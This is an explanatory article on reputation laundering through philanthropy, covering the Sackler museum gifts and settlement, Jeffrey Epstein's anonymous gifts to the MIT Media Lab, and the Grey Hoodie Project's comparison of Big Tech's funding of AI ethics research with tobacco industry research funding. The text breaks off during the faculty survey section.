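# Reputation laundering and technology companies' funding of AI ethics research

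## What reputation laundering is, and the case of the Sackler gifts

Reputation laundering is giving to a respected institution so that its standing improves the public image of a donor whose conduct is, or may come to be, condemned. Critics have made this charge against oligarchs, oil companies, hedge-fund managers and the owners of a painkiller company. They also make it against large technology companies, which pay universities and research centres to study the ethics of artificial intelligence. The charge against technology companies tends to combine two claims that need separate evidence, that donations improve the donor's reputation and that they change what researchers study.

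The suspicion that donors give to improve their reputations is much older than the phrase "reputation laundering." Inside Philanthropy's *Scrutiny of Donors and “Reputation Laundering” is Growing* traces it from Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller to Bill Gates, who began large-scale giving while the US Justice Department was pursuing an antitrust case against Microsoft.

### How it works

Reputation laundering requires four conditions. The donor's reputation is damaged or soon will be. The donor makes a gift. The institution publicly credits the donor with a name on a wall, a seat on a board or praise from the director. Finally, an audience takes the institution's acceptance of the gift as a sign of the donor's good character, presumably because people expect a museum or university to have looked into the donor first.

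The case of the hedge-fund manager Steven Cohen seems to meet the conditions for reputation laundering, but the charge is still doubtful. Cohen's firm, SAC Capital, pleaded guilty to insider trading in 2013 and agreed to pay $1.8 billion. In 2017 Steven and Alexandra Cohen gave $50 million to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, which renamed its largest contiguous gallery after them. The museum's director called the couple "incredible philanthropists". Yet, as Inside Philanthropy points out, the Cohens had given heavily before the prosecution, and Steven Cohen had collected modern art for years.

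Warren Kanders, a vice chairman of the Whitney Museum, had nothing to live down when he gave the museum $10 million. He resigned in July 2019 after protests over the tear gas that his company sold. The product was legal, and nobody had accused him of anything before the protests.

Reputation laundering is only partly like money laundering. A money launderer hides where money came from in order to spend it freely, whereas a donor laundering a reputation gives the money away and needs people to see the gift. Cooley, Prelec and Heathershaw (2022), in *Foreign Donations in the Higher Education Sector*, say the two are alike in their "partial transparency", meaning that the public knows who gave but not how the donor got rich or what conditions came with the gift. This describes the Sacklers well, since museum visitors knew the name but few knew the drug company. It is a poor description of Rockefeller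 or Google, because the sources of their fortunes are well known, and a gift can at most give people a second thing to associate with the name.

### Neighbouring ideas

Ordinary philanthropy also earns public credit, so credit alone does not show that a gift is reputation laundering. The Netflix founder Reed Hastings and Patty Quillin won wide praise in 2020 when they gave $120 million to two historically black colleges and the United Negro College Fund, and they had no scandal to offset.

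A different worry is that the recipient becomes complicit. In 1905 American Congregationalists quarrelled over a gift from Rockefeller to their church's missionary arm. The minister Washington Gladden wanted the church to refuse it because of how Rockefeller had made the money. William Booth, the founder of the Salvation Army, favoured taking such money and held that good use cleansed it. Moody and Pratt (2021), in *Tainted money and tainted donors*, retell the dispute and separate the problem of how someone made the money from the problem of who is giving it. Gladden's objection would apply even if nobody learned of the gift. A university that secretly takes the proceeds of a crime may share in the wrong without improving the criminal's reputation, a point on which the argument over Jeffrey Epstein's anonymous gifts later depended.

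Ethics washing means presenting ethical principles, boards or research as a substitute for changed conduct or binding rules. A company can do this without making a gift or involving an outside institution. Ethics washing overlaps with reputation laundering when the company points to university research that it paid for.

Agenda influence is the effect of funding on which questions researchers study, and it can occur even when every study is sound. A donor can gain standing from a museum wing without affecting research, and an unnamed funder could steer a whole field without gaining any standing. *Paying for a World Class Affiliation* (Cooley, Prelec and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction, treating reputation laundering as a further purpose of gifts that may also shape teaching and research. One gift can do both. Critics accused Jesus College, Cambridge, of reputation laundering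 for the Chinese company Huawei after the college released a white paper that Huawei had funded and its staff had co-written. The accusation concerned Huawei's image, but the arrangement raises at least as serious a question about influence on the research.

### Does the donor have to mean it?

Most definitions of reputation laundering require a purpose. David Rapach, an economist who gave up an endowed chair at Saint Louis University to protest its ties to a donor, describes a gift used "as part of a PR effort" to distract from unethical behaviour. Cooley and colleagues include the word "intentional" in their definition, which they wrote with kleptocrats (rulers and their associates who grow rich by corruption) in mind.

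Donors' motives are mixed and mostly hidden, so it is hard to say what should count as reputation laundering. A collector may give to a museum out of love for the paintings and also enjoy being thanked by influential people. If the charge requires proof of intent, hardly any case will qualify, but ignoring intent would make every donor who later falls into disgrace a launderer, including Kanders.

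It seems better to separate the effect of reputation laundering from the question of whether the donor is to blame. The four conditions are enough to establish the effect, but blaming the donor requires evidence of purpose, such as a publicist's memo or a burst of giving just after an indictment. A museum deciding whether to keep a donor's name on its wall mostly needs to know about the effect.

### Routes through the university, and who checks them

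Universities can improve a person's reputation in more ways than museums can. The 2021 working paper by Cooley and colleagues lists gifts for academic programmes, invitations to speak and favourable admissions decisions. The 2022 article lists four routes. It drops speaking invitations and adds naming rights as one route and honorary degrees and board seats as another.

Programme gifts are probably the most powerful, because they tie the donor to the university's central work. The Ukrainian oligarch Dmitro Firtash, whom US prosecutors later indicted for bribery, paid for Ukrainian studies at Cambridge. He then cited the donations to argue that he could sue the *Kyiv Post* in British courts for damaging his reputation in Britain. The attempt failed, but it is a rare case of a donor trying to use the prestige of a university gift in court.

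Naming rights can outlast a donor's good reputation. After the energy company Enron collapsed in fraud, four American institutions had to reconsider professorships that its former chief executive, Kenneth Lay, had endowed. Board seats bring donors into the governing body. The Russian billionaire Viktor Vekselberg joined the board of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2010, and the university quietly took his name off its list of members after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on him in 2018. Favourable admissions fit the idea of reputation laundering least well. Cooley and colleagues concede that a place for a donor's child in return for money looks more like plain corruption, though it does bring the family prestige.

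In 2020 the same researchers wrote to the 24 large British research universities in the Russell Group to find out how they vet donors. Seventeen replied, and staff at 13 gave long interviews. Only three of 20 leading American universities were willing to talk. All 17 British universities said they had ethical guidelines for gifts. None had formally rejected more than four gifts in the previous year, and some had rejected none. Eight of the 17 had no independent gifts committee and left decisions on large gifts to senior managers, who had the most reason to want the money.

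Interviewees explained the low count by early screening: staff drop an unsuitable prospect long before a committee meets. That may well be true, but the count of formal rejections would look the same if staff hardly screened at all. Other answers were less reassuring. The threshold for a "large" gift ranged from £10,000 at some British universities to $10 million at some American ones. Committees were guided by news coverage, so a donor from a country that wasn't in the news could pass easily. One interviewee saw an advantage in how little anyone can find out about distant donors, because after a scandal "we can say that we honestly did not know."

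### The Sackler gifts

The best-known case of alleged reputation laundering involves museums more than universities. The brothers Arthur, Mortimer and Raymond Sackler, all physicians, built a drug business. The families of Mortimer and Raymond came to own Purdue Pharma, which began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996.

The Irish Times (2023) puts the family's giving to universities, museums and other institutions at tens of millions of dollars. According to Moody and Pratt, nearly every major arts institution, from the Guggenheim to the Louvre, had received sizeable Sackler funding, and most people who knew the name knew it through this patronage. The gifts were small compared with the family's income from Purdue. Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*, reports that family members received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018,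 and that they said nearly half of it went on taxes for the business.

Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading regulators about how addictive OxyContin was. In a 2020 plea deal, it admitted that it had paid doctors through a speakers' programme to prescribe its opioids and had falsely told the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to keep the drugs off the black market. In the case that ended with Purdue's sentencing in April 2026, prosecutors charged only the company, not its owners or employees. Members of the Sackler family deny wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025).

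Museums went on taking the money for a decade after the first plea became public. As late as December 2017, a *New York Times* reporter found few institutions that seemed concerned. Public pressure grew after that. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to OxyContin, founded the group PAIN, led protests at the Metropolitan Museum and called on museums to refuse Sackler money and remove the family's name. Hyperallergic's *Museums Will be Able to Remove Sackler Name Without Penalty* reports that activists accused the family of using art to "artwash" its part in the opioid crisis.

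In March 2019 the National Portrait Gallery in London and the Sackler Trust agreed to drop a £1 million grant, and Tate announced that it would take no more money from the family. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Domino Effect*, the Guggenheim stopped accepting Sackler gifts on 22 March and the Prince's Trust on 25 March. The Sackler Trust suspended its British giving the same day, so that the controversy would "not be a distraction" for applicants. The Metropolitan Museum stopped accepting Sackler gifts in May.

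Institutions can turn down a new gift more easily than they can remove a name they have promised to display. The Metropolitan did not take the Sackler name off its galleries until December 2021. Yale kept it on two professorships and an institute even after the family had agreed to a $6 billion settlement, according to Yale Daily News' *As the Sackler family pays out $6 billion in a settlement*. Tel Aviv University removed the last Sackler name from its faculties in August 2026, and the reason it gave was that the change cleared the way for a major new naming gift, according to Hayet (2026) in *Tel Aviv U. removes Sackler name from science faculty*. The family approved the change, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tel Aviv University plans to rename Sackler Faculty of Exact Sciences*.

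### What the settlement does about the name

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits, and the states negotiated over the use of the Sackler name as well as money. A 2021 deal barred the family from new naming rights for nine years and required it to give up foundations holding at least $175 million, according to the New York Attorney General (2021). *The Sackler Toxic Donor Saga Continues* quotes Maura Healey, then attorney general of Massachusetts, as saying that such a family should not be able to put its name on "our trusted institutions". According to Artnet News, the deal did not release institutions from existing naming agreements, although states had pushed for that. A later version of the deal added this release. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court struck down parts of the earlier settlement, forcing the parties to renegotiate.

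The agreement now in force took effect on 1 May 2026 and is worth $7.4 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026) sets out the terms. The Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion on the first day and owe further instalments over 15 years. They may never again sell opioids in the United States. Purdue's operations passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, whose board has no connection to Purdue. Collection has not been smooth. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 a bankruptcy judge refused to halt the sale of the Connecticut mansion of Richard Sackler, Purdue's former head.

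The *Master Settlement Agreement* (2026) bars Sackler family members from seeking or permitting any new naming right for "Sackler" in return for a donation until they have paid what they owe and sold their remaining drug companies. They may still give, and a recipient may still print a family member's name as a donor, so the clause restricts the most durable form of public credit rather than the gift itself.

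American institutions may remove the Sackler name after giving 45 days' confidential notice. If they announce the removal, they must attribute it to an agreement reached in mediation, and they may not disparage the family in doing so, though academic work is exempt.

Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents about their opioid business. Those files may show whether the family discussed its giving as a way to protect its image. Evidence of that purpose has so far been hard to find.

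### Arthur Sackler

Arthur, the eldest brother, died in 1987, nine years before OxyContin went on sale. His estate sold his share of the drug business to his brothers. Harvard named a museum after him, and the Smithsonian named a gallery of Asian art after him.

Arthur Sackler cannot have given in order to cover for OxyContin, which did not yet exist. His critics answer that he pioneered the aggressive advertising of medicines to doctors, which Purdue later used to sell the drug, but his career is little evidence of why he gave. Whatever his motives, his gifts helped make "Sackler" a name that people saw in museums, and a visitor who reads the surname on a wall does not know which brother paid. His brothers' families could therefore benefit from the reputation he had built. A gift can thus help to launder the reputation of someone other than the giver, who may have done nothing wrong in the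 matter at hand. The *Master Settlement Agreement* distinguishes between the branches of the family by defining the relevant beneficiaries as the spouses and descendants of Mortimer and Raymond. An institution that keeps Arthur's name is being fair to him, but it also continues to display a surname that his brothers' families share.

### Which gifts people will accept

Goldin's campaign showed that a determined group could turn museums against a donor. Rahwan and Leuker, in *When tainted money should fund public goods* (2023), tried to measure how far the wider public shares such objections. They ran experiments with two online samples of Americans (2,019 and 2,566 people) and with 694 professional fundraisers. Each participant read one short description of an unnamed donor and said, on a six-point scale, whether the institution should accept the gift. The researchers randomly varied the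 kind of donor, whether the gift was anonymous and, in the later experiments, whether it was $100 or $100,000. The table gives the share who said the institution should accept the gift.

| Donor | Public | Fundraisers |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of sexual assault, money not from the crime | 36% | – |
| Convicted of investment fraud, money not from the crime | 52% | – |
| Convicted of investment fraud, money from the crime | 18% | – |
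| Convicted of hiding a product's health risks, money from the crime | 22% | – |
| Convicted of investment fraud, source of money unstated | 52% | 37% |
| Runs a company with disputed practices, no recent convictions | 84% | 80% |

The fourth row refers to the Sacklers, but no court had convicted a member of the family, and a conviction was the cue that influenced people most. That evidence makes it less surprising that the museums held out so long.

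The last row is more relevant to technology companies. It averages the results for three kinds of chief executive, whose companies had prompted concerns about racism, the environment or consumers' data privacy. In the data-privacy case, which the researchers chose with criticism of Big Tech in mind, more than 85 per cent of both groups would take the money. Most people do not seem to think such a donor's reputation is bad enough for an institution to refuse the gift.

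Anonymity made gifts only slightly more acceptable. The size of a gift hardly mattered to the public, but fundraisers grew warier as the sum rose. Among fundraisers, 67 per cent would accept $100 from a tainted donor and 50 per cent would accept $100,000. The public also held universities and museums to a slightly higher standard than charities. In a separate survey of just 52 fundraisers, half had dealt with a tainted donor and about a third worked somewhere with a policy on such donors.

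These answers concern imaginary donors and come from online samples that were not representative of the country, and $100,000 is small compared with the gifts that put names on buildings. More importantly for this topic, Rahwan and Leuker did not ask whether anyone thought better of the donor. They asked what the institution should do, how angry or disgusted people felt, and how taking the gift would affect public trust in the institution.

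Commentators mostly offer impressions as evidence for that half of the theory. Michael Massing wrote in the *New York Times* that the museum director's praise was of "inestimable" value to Steven Cohen's reputation. Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University, complained that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, escaped normal scrutiny after pledging to give away $1 billion. Both may be right, but a proper test would compare what people think of the same donor with and without news of the gift.

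## Jeffrey Epstein, the MIT Media Lab and the defence of anonymous gifts

An institution that worries about laundering a donor's reputation can refuse the gift or accept it without public credit. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried the second approach with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and to procuring a minor for prostitution. He served 13 months in jail but was allowed out to work at his own office for up to 12 hours a day. Federal authorities arrested him on sex trafficking charges in July 2019, and he died in custody a month later.

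Much of what the public knows about Epstein's gifts to MIT comes from an inquiry that the university commissioned from the law firm Goodwin Procter. Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, drew on 73 interviews and more than 610,000 emails and other documents. The Tech (2020), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Braceras had represented the university before, and New England Public Media (2020) quotes the MIT biologist Jonathan King calling the report "a whitewash". The report cleared MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, of knowing about the gifts. Its account of how his deputies approved them is hard to doubt, however, because it prints their own emails.

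### The gifts

Epstein made ten gifts to MIT, worth $850,000 in all. Nine of them, worth $750,000, came after his conviction. Of that $750,000, $525,000 was for the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary research laboratory, and $225,000 was for Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering and physics.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $100,000 | Research by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence |
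| 2012 (two gifts) | $100,000 | Research by Seth Lloyd |
| May 2013 | $100,000 | The Media Lab director's discretion |
| 2013–14 (three gifts) | $300,000 | Research by Joscha Bach at the Media Lab |
| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 | Research by Neri Oxman at the Media Lab |
| June 2017 | $125,000 | Research by Seth Lloyd |

These were small sums for a university that received more than $600 million in donations in its 2019 financial year. The Media Lab's director, Joi Ito, hoped for much more. In 2016 he pitched Epstein a $12 million fellowship programme, but neither that nor any of his other large proposals succeeded. Epstein also put $1.25 million into two of Ito's private ventures, more than he gave MIT in 15 years.

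### How three vice presidents approved them

Other universities had turned Epstein down after his conviction, so in 2012 he tested MIT with two gifts of $50,000 for Lloyd's work, "to see if the line jingles", as he put it in an email. Lloyd gave MIT's staff the name of Epstein's assistant instead of Epstein's own. The assistant soon told them who the donor was, but the officer handling the gift did not know about the conviction, and Reif signed a routine letter of thanks. Fundraising staff found the criminal record that November and noted it in the donor database, but did not alert anyone senior. The second $50,000 arrived in December.

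Ito met Epstein at a conference in February 2013. A member of Ito's staff warned him that Epstein "might not be an individual the Lab should work with" and sent him Epstein's Wikipedia entry, which said that at least 40 girls had come forward. In May Epstein sent an unsolicited $100,000. Staff preparing the thank-you letter looked him up, and the question of whether to accept the gift went to three vice presidents: Jeffrey Newton, who ran fundraising; Gregory Morgan, the general counsel; and Israel Ruiz, the treasurer.

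MIT had no policy on controversial donors, and its gift committee rarely considered individual gifts. Newton at first planned to return the money. Ito objected, writing that the $100,000 mattered less than "what happens if he is interested in a much larger gift". By Newton's account, Ito also suggested that Epstein swap donations with someone else's foundation to conceal the source of the money.

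Newton, Morgan and Ruiz then agreed on a compromise. MIT would keep the $100,000 and accept more from Epstein on these conditions:

- MIT would record every gift as anonymous, and Epstein would not publicise it.
- The gifts would be relatively small.
- The gifts would be unrestricted, so that Epstein could not dictate their use.

Newton told his staff to mark all of Epstein's gifts as anonymous and to send no more letters from the president. They relabelled the 2012 gifts too. Donors often ask for anonymity, but nobody the lawyers interviewed could recall another case in which MIT had imposed it.

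The conditions soon loosened. In December 2014 Ruiz told Ito that gifts under $10 million would be acceptable, and in 2017 he recalled the limit as $5 million a year. The money was also not unrestricted in the ordinary sense. Five months after the compromise, MIT took $150,000 to support Joscha Bach, a researcher whom Epstein had introduced to Ito. The Media Lab hired Bach in large part because Epstein subsidised the cost. A donor who helps choose a researcher also helps decide what is studied, so this looks like agenda influence, and anonymity did not prevent it.

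### Publicity and exposure

Epstein publicised his ties to MIT. Websites linked to him listed MIT and the Media Lab among the recipients of his money. In 2014 he also claimed credit for two MIT projects that he had not funded. One was a coding program for small children, and the press release for it called him an "MIT Financier".

MIT complained about the false claims but kept taking Epstein's money. When a Reuters reporter asked in January 2015 what Epstein was paying for, the Media Lab denied the false claims but did not mention his real gifts. That October, a colleague asked Ruiz about a further $100,000, and he answered that there would be a problem only if Epstein did not stay anonymous.

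In February 2019 Media Lab staff turned down $25,000 from Epstein. One of them pointed out that the lab had just given an award to the founders of the #MeToo movement. On 6 September *The New Yorker* published an article on the gifts and the efforts to hide them. *Philanthropy Daily* quotes an email from the article in which Peter Cohen, the Media Lab's head of fundraising, wrote "Jeffrey money, needs to be anonymous". Ito resigned on 7 September.

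Ito (2026) still defends the arrangement, writing that MIT's senior leaders approved the gifts and made them anonymous so that Epstein could not use them to improve his reputation. The emails confirm that they approved the gifts. He also writes that he never became aware of evidence of the "horrific conduct" that has since come to light, although the entry his staff sent him in 2013 described allegations of serial abuse.

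### The argument for anonymity

Ito's explanation is a short form of an argument that his friend Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, made in "On Joi and MIT", an essay he published after the resignation. It can be set out in steps:

1. A gift launders a reputation only if the public gives the donor credit for it.
2. An anonymous gift brings no public credit.
3. An anonymous gift therefore cannot launder a reputation.
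4. The money can still pay for good research.

It follows that a university taking a bad person's money should hide the name, not announce it.

Lessig sorted donors into four classes. According to Philanthropy Daily, the most innocent are people such as Tom Hanks, whose wealth "comes from nothing but doing good". At the other end are convicted criminals and people offering what Lessig called "blood money". He would ban gifts from either group unless the gifts were anonymous. Many people took MIT's secrecy as a sign of moral failing, but in a passage that Köver and Fanta quote in *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig*, he wrote, "I see it as exactly the opposite".

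The argument has some force. It would rule out naming galleries after the Sacklers, and it offers a way to distinguish donors who want to support research from those seeking public credit.

Lessig nevertheless thought that MIT should have refused Epstein. He sued the *New York Times* over a headline implying otherwise, and *LESSIG v NYT (Archived)* quotes his essay, which called taking the money a mistake "even if anonymous". His reasons are personal. Ito asked him for advice before taking the money, and in *NYT*, a podcast script, Lessig recalls answering with something like "if you are sure".

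Lessig had himself been abused for years as a child, and he came to believe that he had answered as a lawyer when his friend needed to hear from a survivor. He reasons that universities keep few secrets, so a student who had survived abuse might one day learn that a man like Epstein had paid for her laboratory. He thinks this would hurt her in a way that a Sackler or Koch building would not, because it could make it impossible for her to work there. The philosopher Kate Manne, whom Köver and Fanta also quote, complained that the essay left out the girls Epstein had abused.

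Lessig later recognised that the four steps omit the harm to people inside the university when an anonymous donor's name becomes public. This omission does not refute the steps, but the MIT documents give reason to doubt them.

### What anonymity did at MIT

A donor can gain credit in private even when a gift is anonymous. Epstein visited MIT at least nine times between 2013 and 2017, mostly at Ito's invitation. He met senior professors, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and an executive of the John Templeton Foundation, a possible funder of the lab. The lawyers found no evidence that anyone in MIT's central administration knew of the visits.

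Epstein had similar access at Harvard, where he visited the offices of one research programme more than 40 times between 2010 and 2018. The programme also featured him on its website at his request. Harvard's inquiry called this "part of a larger effort to rehabilitate his image", according to Harvard Magazine's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Harvard ties detailed in official report* (2020).

Such contacts helped Epstein win over other people. Ito told the lawyers that Epstein's high-profile connections had largely convinced him. Linda Stone, who had introduced the two men, advised Ito to answer doubts by pointing to Epstein's gifts to Harvard, and a Media Lab employee cited Harvard's example when arguing for keeping the first $100,000. In November 2013 Stone relayed to Ito that Harvard would not let a professor take Epstein's money, but the lawyers found no evidence that Ito told anyone at MIT. Epstein's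 reputation could therefore grow among a few dozen influential people even if the public never heard about his gifts.

Anonymity also depends on the donor's silence, which an institution cannot guarantee. MIT's only real sanction was to stop taking Epstein's money, which it did not do. The secrecy may even have helped him, since MIT could not fully correct his claims without revealing what it had accepted.

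A defender of anonymity could reply that MIT merely ran the policy badly. MIT could have barred Epstein from campus and returned his money after the first press release. Braceras and colleagues fault the vice presidents for failing to foresee the visits. A stricter policy would probably have denied Epstein most of what he wanted, but that would have left him with less reason to give. The prospect of a much larger gift was Ito's main argument for keeping the first one.

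Secrecy also made the gifts harder to stop. According to the executive committee of MIT's governing board, relabelling the gifts hid their number and size from all but a few people. They were hidden even from the committee's chairman, Robert Millard. When Ito asked him in 2016 for help raising money from Epstein, Millard requested the university's file on Epstein, and the database showed no history of giving. He told Ito that anonymous was "not the same as secret", and later told the lawyers that a donor may ask for anonymity but an institution should not insist on secrecy.

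Millard's distinction shows a difference between Lessig's argument and what MIT did. Lessig wanted to deny the donor a benefit. The vice presidents wanted that too, according to Braceras and colleagues, but they were also protecting MIT, and the emails are mostly about the danger to the university. Morgan wrote in 2017 that the question was "reputational risk to MIT" and advised his colleagues to assume that "eventually everything becomes public". If so, anonymity only delays the public's judgement, and people can then condemn the concealment as well as the gift.

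### The gifts from Bill Gates and Leon Black

In 2014 Epstein claimed to have arranged anonymous gifts to the MIT Media Lab of $2 million from Bill Gates and $5 million from Leon Black, co-founder of the investment firm Apollo. Together these came to more than eight times what Epstein himself gave MIT.

Gates's representatives told Goodwin Procter that Epstein had nothing to do with the gift, and that Gates's support for MIT had "always been completely independent of Mr. Epstein". Black had acknowledged giving to charities affiliated with Epstein but had not said whether Epstein asked him to give to MIT. The lawyers found no evidence that either man was passing on Epstein's money.

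There were already signs that Epstein was linked to the Gates gift. Axios' *The anatomy of Bill Gates' Jeffrey Epstein-facilitated MIT donations* (2019) describes a September 2014 email in which Epstein told Ito that Gates wanted a write-up of a Media Lab science programme. Gates told Ito about the $2 million less than a month later. Peter Cohen said at the time that the lab had not asked for the money and that Ito had not spoken to Gates.

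On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released about three million pages of files on Epstein. The Tech's *New emails show Epstein’s ties to MIT donations from Bill Gates* uses them to describe both gifts. In October 2014 Larry Cohen, a senior adviser to Gates, asked Epstein to tell MIT that the wire transfer would go out on 3 November. When Epstein asked the next month whether the donation had arrived, Cohen replied that it would go out any day.

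In emails from 2015, Peter Cohen wanted to know whether Black wished to be anonymous, and suggested that Ito have Epstein ask Black. In October Ito told Epstein that the first $1 million had arrived and that he was waiting for the other $4 million. When MIT's staff asked how to handle a reminder, Ito forwarded the question to Epstein, who answered "send remindr".

The Tech concludes that the emails appear to contradict Gates's denial. An adviser used Epstein to tell MIT when the money would come, which is certainly hard to reconcile with complete independence. The emails show Epstein carrying messages and tracking payments, but they do not establish that either man gave because Epstein asked, or that the money was Epstein's. The newspaper reports no new comment from Gates or Black, but it cites a 2020 statement in which Black's spokesperson said that nobody from the inquiry had contacted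 him and called suggestions that he had not cooperated "categorically false". Braceras had said that he was unable to connect with Black's representatives.

The vice presidents' conditions applied only to Epstein's own gifts. As a go-between, he could help the Media Lab on a far larger scale, and earn its gratitude, without appearing in the gift records. He also seems to have wanted public credit. A trust he set up in 2014 named MIT as a contingent beneficiary, with the money to form "The Jeffrey E. Epstein Fund" for student aid, according to The Tech's *Epstein’s ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026).

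### What MIT changed

MIT put Lloyd on paid leave in January 2020, but he has kept his tenured post. The university also pledged $850,000 to charities for survivors of sexual abuse. MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein* reports that three senior officials began overseeing checks on every "reasonably significant" gift while two committees worked on permanent rules.

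MIT's *General Gift Acceptance Principles* now allow the university to decline a gift that would damage its reputation or that the donor acquired unlawfully. Donors may still ask MIT to withhold their names from the public, but the names will be known within the university.

These principles might not have kept Epstein out. His conviction did not concern how he made his money, and the vice presidents had already considered MIT's reputation in 2013, when they decided that anonymity would protect it. Braceras and colleagues urged MIT to weigh the damage to its own community as well, particularly to survivors of abuse. The published principles do not mention such damage.

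The Tech's *MIT to “monitor” the release of Epstein files before probe decision* (2026) reports that MIT's current president, Sally Kornbluth, said in February that MIT was not running an internal investigation into the new files. She said that a gift acceptance committee and senior leaders now vet donors, that MIT has turned down "significant" gifts, and that transparency mattered most. The previous June, MIT had stopped publishing its Brown Book, which listed how much its research sponsors contributed. A spokesperson said this brought the university's financial reports into line with typical practice.

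## The Grey Hoodie Project and the comparison with Big Tobacco

A technology company that funds research on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) has products for the researchers to study, unlike Jeffrey Epstein when he donated to MIT. The findings could hurt the company's sales or lead to regulation. Tobacco companies were in a similar position in the 1950s, when they began to fund research on smoking and health. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) uses that history as a guide to what technology companies might gain by paying for university research. Mohamed Abdalla was then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School.

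The brothers define Big Tech as 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They chose the companies through discussions and a vote with people outside the project. They deliberately kept the list short because adding a company such as Oracle could only raise their counts.

### The tobacco companies' research fund

In 1952 *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the carton", an article about studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Demand for cigarettes soon fell. In 1954 the tobacco companies replied with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers. In it, the companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". Inside the companies, staff had already accepted the studies' conclusions.

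The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the campaign. Mohamed Abdalla said on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020) that the firm also came up with the idea of funding academics.

The tobacco companies set up a committee to fund independent scientists, and in 1964 they renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the Council had awarded more than $130 million in grants, which had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

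Distinguished scientists sat on the Council's advisory board, but lawyers usually decided what to fund. They turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking is dangerous, and looked for projects that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. This is a very clear case of agenda influence, because a scientist could do honest work on birds and still help draw attention away from cigarettes.

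In Project Whitecoat, which began in the 1980s, Philip Morris International looked for European scientists with no previous ties to the tobacco industry who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. The Abdallas' title, "The Grey Hoodie Project", alludes to this project, replacing the scientist's white coat with the programmer's grey hoodie.

### Four goals

Abdalla and Abdalla use this history to identify four goals a company can pursue by funding universities, and look for a parallel to each in the technology industry.

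A company may fund research because it wants to look responsible. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over harm from cigarettes, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received Council grants. The Abdallas compare this with Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's promise to the US Senate in 2018 that "independent academics" would study the abuse of social media in elections. They also point to Google's public tallies of its papers on responsible AI, and to the Partnership on AI, a body that the large technology companies founded. These companies were plainly citing research as proof of good character, but the Abdallas do not measure whether it improved anyone's opinion of them.

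Another goal is to influence what universities do. Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there had helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The technology examples are milder than this retaliation. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, had taken Big Tech money every year since it began. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, held several workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019, and all but one had an organiser with present or recent links to Big Tech. The exception, a workshop on financial services, featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Sponsorship on this scale gives companies a say in what people discuss.

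Shaping research questions is the goal that matters most for agenda influence. The Council for Tobacco Research steered money away from the effects of smoking and towards the basic science of cancer, which threatened sales less. For technology, the Abdallas cite leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". They infer that company grants to universities may go through similar vetting, but they have no document to show it.

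The Grey Hoodie Project offers a closer parallel with Big Tobacco in a workshop that Google researchers organised on federated learning, a way of training a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. The workshop dealt more with keeping data confidential than with privacy as a human right. This narrowed the subject, though engineers at a technical workshop might have narrowed it the same way without Google.

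Finally, a company may want to find sympathetic academics, as Philip Morris did with Project Whitecoat. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. A former member of Google's policy and public relations staff described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Google denies that its academic partnerships do this. "The Grey Hoodie Project" also draws on an article in which Rodrigo Ochigame reported that Schmidt had asked Joi Ito whether to fund a certain professor.

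### Intent

Abdalla and Abdalla write in their abstract that Big Tech can "actively distort the academic landscape to suit its needs", but later say they are not accusing the companies of deliberate manipulation because they cannot prove it. The public knows what the tobacco companies intended only because litigation forced out their internal papers, and at the time no court case had done the same for technology companies' research funding. Leaks have since exposed some of Meta's internal research on harm to teenagers, but not why the company gives money to universities.

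The brothers argue instead that funding distorts research whatever the funder intends. Researchers need grants, so they will adjust their proposals to what a funder is likely to approve. People exposed to a company's view of ethics for years may also come to share it without noticing.

Google has used a version of this argument itself. When the Campaign for Accountability, an American non-profit, criticised Google's payments to academics, the company questioned the group's work because Oracle, a rival, had funded it. The same reasoning would apply to research that Google funds.

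### The faculty survey

To find out how common such funding is, the Abdallas went through the websites and CVs of tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 267 faculty members, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

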